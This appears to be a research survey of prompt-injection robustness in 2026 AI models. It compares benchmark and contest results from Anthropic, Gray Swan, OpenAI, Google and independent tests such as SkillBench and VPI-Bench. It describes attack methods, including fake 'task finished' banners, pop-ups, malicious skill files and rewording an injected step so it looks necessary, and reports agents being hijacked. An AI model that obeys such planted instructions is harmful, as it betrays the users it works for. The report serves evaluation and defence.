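Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, may have a level of protection that Anthropic did not test. Anthropic states that Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, and that it left this middle configuration out of the test to compare the raw model with its safest setting. The rate for Opus 5 in Cowork without auto mode is therefore unknown, although it probably lies between 0% and 3.7%. Developers who run the same model in their own framework may have neither the probes nor auto mode.

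The July browser results for Opus 5 also leave out false alarms, which Anthropic did report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and success on ordinary tasks. They therefore don't rule out that auto mode sometimes makes the user's task fail when it blocks an attack, as the judge in DoomArena did.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic compares its models with rivals' on a benchmark derived from the contest against thirteen models. The first edition has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other developers' models ran in their public versions, with any safeguards those include.

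Gray Swan later rebuilt the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Anthropic used that version to test Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | First edition, 28 scenarios | September edition, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
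| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

On the first edition of the tests, Opus 5's rate was 2.0%, well under half of Opus 4.8's 5.5% on the same attacks. On the second edition, Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8%, and Fable 5's rose by a similar factor. The tests changed more than the models did, so comparing Opus 4.8's rate on the first edition with Opus 5's on the second would hide most of the improvement.

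The gap between developers is large. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which is more often than 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. With 15 attempts on Sol, at least one succeeded 20% of the time. That figure would have been 38% if each attempt had had an equal and independent chance, so the successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. Sol was no more resistant than GPT-5.5, and the two less capable GPT-5.6 models were less resistant than Sol.

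The benchmark may favour Claude in some ways. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, and in the original contest such attacks rarely worked on the most resistant Claude models, so the set may contain few that exploit Claude's particular weaknesses. Models that were targets in a contest also tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. For that reason, Anthropic warned readers in July not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, and it dropped such models from the September results. But rivals' models may have had safeguards that Claude's lacked, in which case the benchmark would underestimate Claude's lead.

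Claude's rates are now so low that they are based on only a few successful attacks. Anthropic counted four in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself and one in the 1,653 runs that a fallback model answered for it. Together, that is five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07% per run, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.16%.

Most of those successes were in computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in computer use 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, but was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of its computer-use results.

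### Tool use and the live contest

Before 2026, the main Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's cards was Agent Red Teaming, which covered only tool use and measured how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder gives attack success rates of up to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which did worse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic retired the benchmark in mid-2026 because its newer models scored too close to perfect for the test to distinguish them.

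A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated in this way, whereas human attackers can adapt to the current model. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic had Gray Swan run a one-week contest with prizes, in which expert attackers tried 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they faced. The Claude models ran without product safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers sell them.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Computer use | All settings |
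|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 6.66% |

As in the first contest, these are shares of all valid attempts, including weak ones. Each person could score only once per scenario and model. This probably lowers the figures most for vulnerable models, because someone who found a reliable attack could not repeat it for more successes.

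In this contest, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 did best in computer use, the opposite of Fable 5.1's result on the benchmark. The contest had only three computer-use scenarios, and a rate of 0.07% is one successful attack in about 1,400 tries. The result shows that these models are hard to hijack in those three scenarios, but not that computer use is safer than other settings.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports injection results in less detail than Anthropic does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which fits on a single page, and a separate one on user confirmations during computer use. Anthropic's Opus 5 card discusses injection over seven pages. VentureBeat noted that the Opus 4.6 card breaks its rates down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, and a reader needs all three to tell a model that resists injection itself from one that relies on safeguards.

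OpenAI also reported injections and confirmations in separate sections for Operator. Separate sections don't show how the two interact, so Liao and colleagues had to measure that as outsiders.

Much of the evidence on OpenAI's and Google's newer models comes from the system cards of a competitor, Anthropic. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, which limits Anthropic's influence over the scores, but Anthropic chose which results to discuss. The overall figures of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash combine coding, tool use and computer use, so they do not show how often either model obeys an injection while operating a screen. They also reflect any safeguards included in the models' public versions, and the effect of those safeguards cannot be separated from the models' own resistance to injection.

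### When the attacker changes

The clearest warning about the whole series comes from the coding tests. Anthropic ran two versions of Shade on the same model and the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario for each version. The results below are for models with extended thinking.

| Model | Older attacker, model alone | Stronger attacker, model alone | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
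| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones. Its low success rate shows that attacks developed on the old models transferred poorly, which is weaker evidence of resistance than resisting an attacker trained for longer on more varied attacks. That stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that gives the attacker more than a real one would have, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. This is a good reason not to read 90.93% as the real-world risk, but it applies to the older attacker's rates too.

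The coding figures do not apply directly to computer use, where Shade trained on the 14 test scenarios themselves, so the results do not depend on transfer from older models in the same way. Still, Opus 5's 0.54% measures its resistance to one version of one attacker, and a stronger version could change both the rate and the ranking. In coding, for instance, Sonnet 5 had a lower rate than Opus 5 against both attackers, but its lead was about 2 points against the older one and 71 against the stronger.

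The September figures also differ from July's because of a safeguard against misuse by users. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack in this test. The older attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of coding attempts in the July card and 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. In Fable 5.1's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, and neither did any of the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker.

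Anthropic has been open about these problems, and it published the stronger attacker's results even though they made its models look worse. But it still decides which tests enter a card. It says the 129 browser environments were never seen in training, but does not say this when it presents the 14 computer-use scenarios.

Gray Swan is the main outside tester, and it works closely with the developers it tests. The contest paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Having several companies involved makes it less likely that one of them shaped the contest to suit itself, but every developer involved had early knowledge of how the tests worked.

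The newest claims have had the least outside checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release, but does not link them to the claim about injection. The live contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when that model's card appeared in July.

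## Published attacks repeated on 2026 models

Developers compare new models on tests that change from one report to the next. Another way to measure progress is to run old attacks on new models. Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, did this in June 2026 with hand-written versions of attacks from earlier papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 obeyed none of them in 140 trials. But the same two models often obeyed instructions that Saban planted in files for coding agents.

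### 793 runs on eight websites

Saban built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop, an email client and a personnel portal. He wrote 24 tasks that take 4 to 12 actions each, six tasks that only involve reading something off a page, and 56 attack texts based on descriptions in published papers. The agents saw a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and had 10 to 15 steps. Most attacks contained a marker, such as a made-up web address or employee number. A script counted an attack as successful if the agent typed or opened something containing the marker, or made a change the user had not asked for.

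| Runs | Models | Number | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 564 | 6.5% |
| Multi-step tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 31 | 0% and 17% |
| Four system prompts | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 0% |
| Attacks on the agent's reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Eight kinds of attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 0% after an exclusion |
| Altered page elements | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0% |
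| Four system prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 0% |
| Imitations of published attacks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0% |

Most of the 793 runs are reading tasks on older models. Nearly all the successful attacks in those runs used false messages that the task was already finished, which made the agent stop early. These successes at least show that the script could detect an agent that obeyed. The 17% for GPT-4o is one successful attack in six runs, on tasks the model could not do anyway.

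Only 158 runs tested the two 2026 models. Saban excluded 18 of these, all on a task that asked for a bank balance, because the balance he had recorded as correct no longer matched the one on the page. Each model had obeyed one attack on that task, stopping without reporting the balance after a banner said the task was finished. There is a good case for counting both as successful attacks, because a wrong answer key affects the score on the user's task but not whether the agent obeyed the banner. Saban reports that attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 runs with the exclusion (95% interval up to 2.6%) and 2 of 158 without it (up to 4.5%).

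Four of the 140 runs contained no attack. The rest were 80 runs of Sonnet 4.6 and 56 of GPT-5.4, so the upper limits on the attack success rate are about 4.5% and 6.4% respectively. Some attacks may also have failed because the agent was unable to carry them out, not because it resisted. GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in all ten runs of one of the two tasks used for the imitations of published attacks, replying to an email. Counting only the 28 runs in which the agent completed the user's task, no attack succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also obeyed none of 20 imitations, but it completed only one of its users' tasks.

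Saban also varied the system prompt. One version gave no safety guidance, one told the agent to follow any notices on the page, and one called all page content untrusted. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack and completed every task with all three prompts, and he concludes that the resistance comes from the model's weights. He did not vary the prompt for GPT-5.4. If the 24 runs on Sonnet 4.6 were spread evenly, each prompt had six, and no successes in six runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 46%. In an earlier set of runs, before he fixed a bug, one attack succeeded under the prompt with no safety guidance, but this did not recur. Varying the prompt also can't distinguish the effects of a model's training from those of filters its provider may run.

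### Pop-ups and messages from VPI-Bench

In a separate test, Saban ran 50 cases on VPI-Bench's imitation websites, 25 for each model. He counted attempts instead of completed attacks because the injected tasks often led to real Google login pages that the agents could not get past. The models attempted one of the 30 attacks on the three pop-up sites and five of the 20 in chat and email. Each model made three of the six attempts, and neither typed any private data.

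A difference this large between pop-ups and messages would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so it is probably real. The pop-up rate of one in 30 is also far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 attempt rates on the pop-up sites, which were 42% or more. The evidence of progress on messages is much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to carry out about 36% of the chat and email attacks in Browser-Use, and the drop from that to five of 20 could easily be chance.

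Saban infers that safety training has dealt with pop-ups but not yet with malicious messages. He tested a small part of VPI-Bench's 306 cases and used a different framework, so his results can't show how much of the drop on pop-ups came from the models. He also compares his rates with VPI-Bench's headline success rates, but its attempt rates would be the better comparison.

### Planted instructions for coding agents

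Coding agents can load skill files, which contain instructions and commands for a procedure. Developers often download these files from strangers. In Saban's second benchmark, SkillBench, an attacker had written the skill file, and the user asked for ordinary work such as saving recent changes to a project. The agent worked in a simulated terminal, and a language model judged whether it had carried out the attacker's goal. Saban relabelled 5% of the verdicts by hand and agreed with at least 90% of those.

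The browser counts below are calculated from the separate groups of runs, without the bank task and the runs that had no attack.

| Model | Browser attacks | Most successful skill file | All skill files tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 80 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 56 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |

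All of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from one of the three files tried on it, which it obeyed in 100% of runs. The other two, including the file that worked best on GPT-5.4, never worked in 80 runs. The 33% average would therefore have been different if Saban had chosen other files. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to a wider range of files, since the five other than the most effective one succeeded in 62% of runs.

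Saban argues that developers have trained their models hardest against browser attacks, which public benchmarks cover well, and that this resistance does not carry over to coding. Both tests used the same weights, so the results show that a model can resist attacks in one setting and fail in another. They don't show that uneven training is the reason, because the tests also differed in whether the user wanted the agent to follow the material containing the attack. A developer who loads a skill file wants the agent to follow it, while the users in the browser tests wanted a form filled in or an email answered and had not asked the agent to follow anything on the page.

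That difference changed the result in RedTeamCUA, since most agents almost never obeyed injections when the user wanted only a report. Saban answers the objection by pointing out that in both of his tests, the user is well-meaning and a stranger wrote the text. He adds that if the settings do differ, that is another reason to report rates separately for each. The second point is sound, but it doesn't support his claim about training.

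He may also have put more work into the coding attacks. SkillBench contains 54 numbered methods, at least one derived from another, while the imitations of published browser attacks were ten texts based on descriptions in other people's papers.

### An audit of six papers

Saban then asked whether anyone could still reproduce the high rates in earlier work. For each of six papers, he recorded whether the model was still available and whether the attack text was public. Three of the six are new to this report. RL-Hammer is an attacker model trained by trial and error, TRAP tests persuasive text on web agents, and MUZZLE is a program that revises its attacks after watching the agent.

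| Paper | Headline rate | Target | Target available | Attack text public | Saban's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98%, 26% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Older model, no | No | 0 of 40 |
| WASP | 58.3% (attempts) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | 0 of 40 |
| TRAP | 25% | Six models | Some | No | 0 of 40 |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9%, 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of two | No | Not tried |
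| MUZZLE | "High" | Several | Some | No | 0 of 2 |
| Pop-ups | 86% | GPT-4o | Older model | Partly | 1 of 30 |

He concludes that four of the six combine a retired target with unreleased attack text, and that their rates can never be reproduced. The table does not support that count, since only WASP has a plain "no" in both columns. The table lists one of RedTeamCUA's two targets as unavailable, but an appendix lists both as available. The 86% for pop-ups is the average over five models, not GPT-4o's rate.

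Saban's entries for attack text are also doubtful for at least two papers, RedTeamCUA and WASP. Liao and colleagues link to RedTeamCUA's code and print the template behind every injection, and two other teams have since run the benchmark. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a defence for browser agents, describes WASP as open-source. Saban's column covers optimised text, but both benchmarks use fixed text that no program tuned, so they can be repeated without an optimised version.

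The zeros in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look. The three entries of "0 of 40" refer to the same 40 runs, which tested each of ten texts on two tasks and two models. Most of the texts imitate a single paper or none, so only about four runs test WASP's technique. If the imitation worked as often as WASP's attacks were completed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.6%), four runs would produce no successes 86% of the time. If it worked as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted WASP's attacks (58.3%), four runs would produce no successes only 3% of the time. The four runs are therefore decent evidence against an attempt rate as high as in 2025, but almost no evidence about completed attacks.

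Other researchers support the conclusion that WASP's original attacks are out of date. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, report that these attacks no longer succeed against recent models. In *Prismata* (2026), WASP's plain attacks succeeded only once against an agent without the defence under test. The ceLLMate team found WASP's attacks too weak to test a defence, so it used a script that imitated a fully hijacked agent instead.

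Saban's complaint about unreleased attackers also has support from a Google DeepMind report. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that outsiders can reproduce almost none of the adaptive attacks when a new model appears, because most research groups withhold the code and the attacker for fear of misuse.

### Does machine-optimised wording explain the gap?

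Saban attributes most of the difference between the published rates and his zeros to wording. He argues that a program rewarded for successful attacks can find odd phrasing that safety training never covered, while text written by people resembles what models have learned to reject. This plausibly explains RL-Hammer's 98% on GPT-4o. But it can't explain the audited rates in general, because pop-ups, WASP and RedTeamCUA all reached high rates without such a program, using ordinary text that models from 2024 and 2025 often obeyed.

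Saban tried to test the explanation with an automated attacker, which added text to five of his hand-written attacks and had up to five tries at each combination of attack and task. It scored 0 of 50 on each model, at a total cost of about $10. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, and none did, so it had nothing to build on and in effect made 100 guesses at random wording. Saban acknowledges that this doesn't show a well-funded optimiser would fail, but it also gives no evidence that one would succeed. He writes that his explanation would hold whichever way the run came out, so the run could not have tested it.

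Handwritten attacks provide stronger evidence against the explanation. RedTeamCUA's single fixed template succeeded in half of the end-to-end cases on Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before Sonnet 4.6, and in 16% of the cases that Xiong and colleagues drew at random. Saban did not repeat RedTeamCUA, because his planned models did not include the ones it had tested.

Anthropic's own results for Sonnet 4.6 are harder to reconcile with Saban's, in which every attack on the model failed. Saban cites an Anthropic system card in which the success rate of browser injections fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6, and takes this to confirm that browser resistance had improved greatly. In Anthropic's 2026 browser test, however, red-teamers hijacked Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards in 50.7% of attempts. The red-teamers could revise their attacks after a failure, whereas Saban's texts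 were fixed, but both tested the same model in a browser.

His results for an older model also suggest that his test was easy to pass. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, obeyed no attack in 95 multi-step runs on his websites, but Nikolić and colleagues hijacked it after strengthening WASP. They kept WASP's 12 attacker goals on the copy of GitLab and gave the posts less conspicuous titles. They also changed the user's request, because an agent could complete the original without reading the post that held the injection. The attacks then succeeded in 17% of cases (±8 points), or 8% (±8) with a warning in the system prompt. Sonnet 4 completed all of its users' tasks when there was no attack, so a lack of ability does not explain why the other attacks failed.

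That result partly supports Saban, because a program rewrote three of the 12 attacks. It used another model to revise the text for up to five rounds and kept the first version that worked. A rate of 17% is about two attacks in 12, so the successes could all come from the three rewritten attacks. But the rewritten texts are readable English, without the odd phrasing that Saban blames for the high published rates. This suggests that revising a text against the target model helps an attacker, whether a program or a person does it.

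Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger and newer models. In their own experiments, the strongest attacker did better partly because it made the injected step look necessary for the user's task and worded it less suspiciously. Saban's user requests left little room for an injected step to seem necessary, whereas RedTeamCUA's users asked the agent to follow instructions on a page. This difference could explain much of the gap between the two tests' results. Running Sonnet 4.6 on RedTeamCUA twice, once with the original template and once with Saban's texts in the same places, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

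### Adaptive attacks in November 2026

Kurakin and colleagues agree with Saban that fixed attacks have stopped working on leading models, and date this to mid-2025. In November 2026 they reported results for an adaptive attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and make up to 320 attempts in total at each scenario. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon powered the attacking agents. These rates are 100% minus the report's resistance rates.

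| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was clearly the most resistant. The 95% interval around its 34% rate runs from about 25% to 44%, well below every other model's rate. The difference between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash could easily be due to chance.

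Attack success depended on the attacking model as well as the target. When any of the three Flash models powered the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted up to 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. With Argon as the attacker and the same limit, attacks on Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Flash attackers succeeded in 23 to 27 scenarios and Argon in 66. A model that resists every attack from one attacker can therefore have a substantial failure rate against a better one in the same scenarios. Saban's automated attacker had five tries per case, while the attackers here had as many as 320.

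These rates come from agents that used tools without looking at a screen, so the models could rank differently in computer use. The researchers also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as an unrelated call that logs someone's blood pressure. Models sometimes refuse an injected action because it is harmful, and the researchers wanted to remove that reason and measure only whether models obey injected instructions. Using harmless goals probably makes the rates higher than they would be for theft or deletion.

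Google ran its own models with their outer defences off, and the test included no Claude or GPT models as targets. In a smaller test, the researchers left Google's defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, most of which have harmful goals. A version of their attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of the 80 within 25 attempts, while a publicly available attack program succeeded in two. The success rate was much lower than in the main test, possibly because of the defences, the harmful goals, the weaker attacker or the smaller number of attempts, since all four changed at once.

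*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that do operate a screen, using 24 cases from RedTeamCUA's Reddit scenario. It reports that the attacks succeeded within three attempts in 66.67% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.
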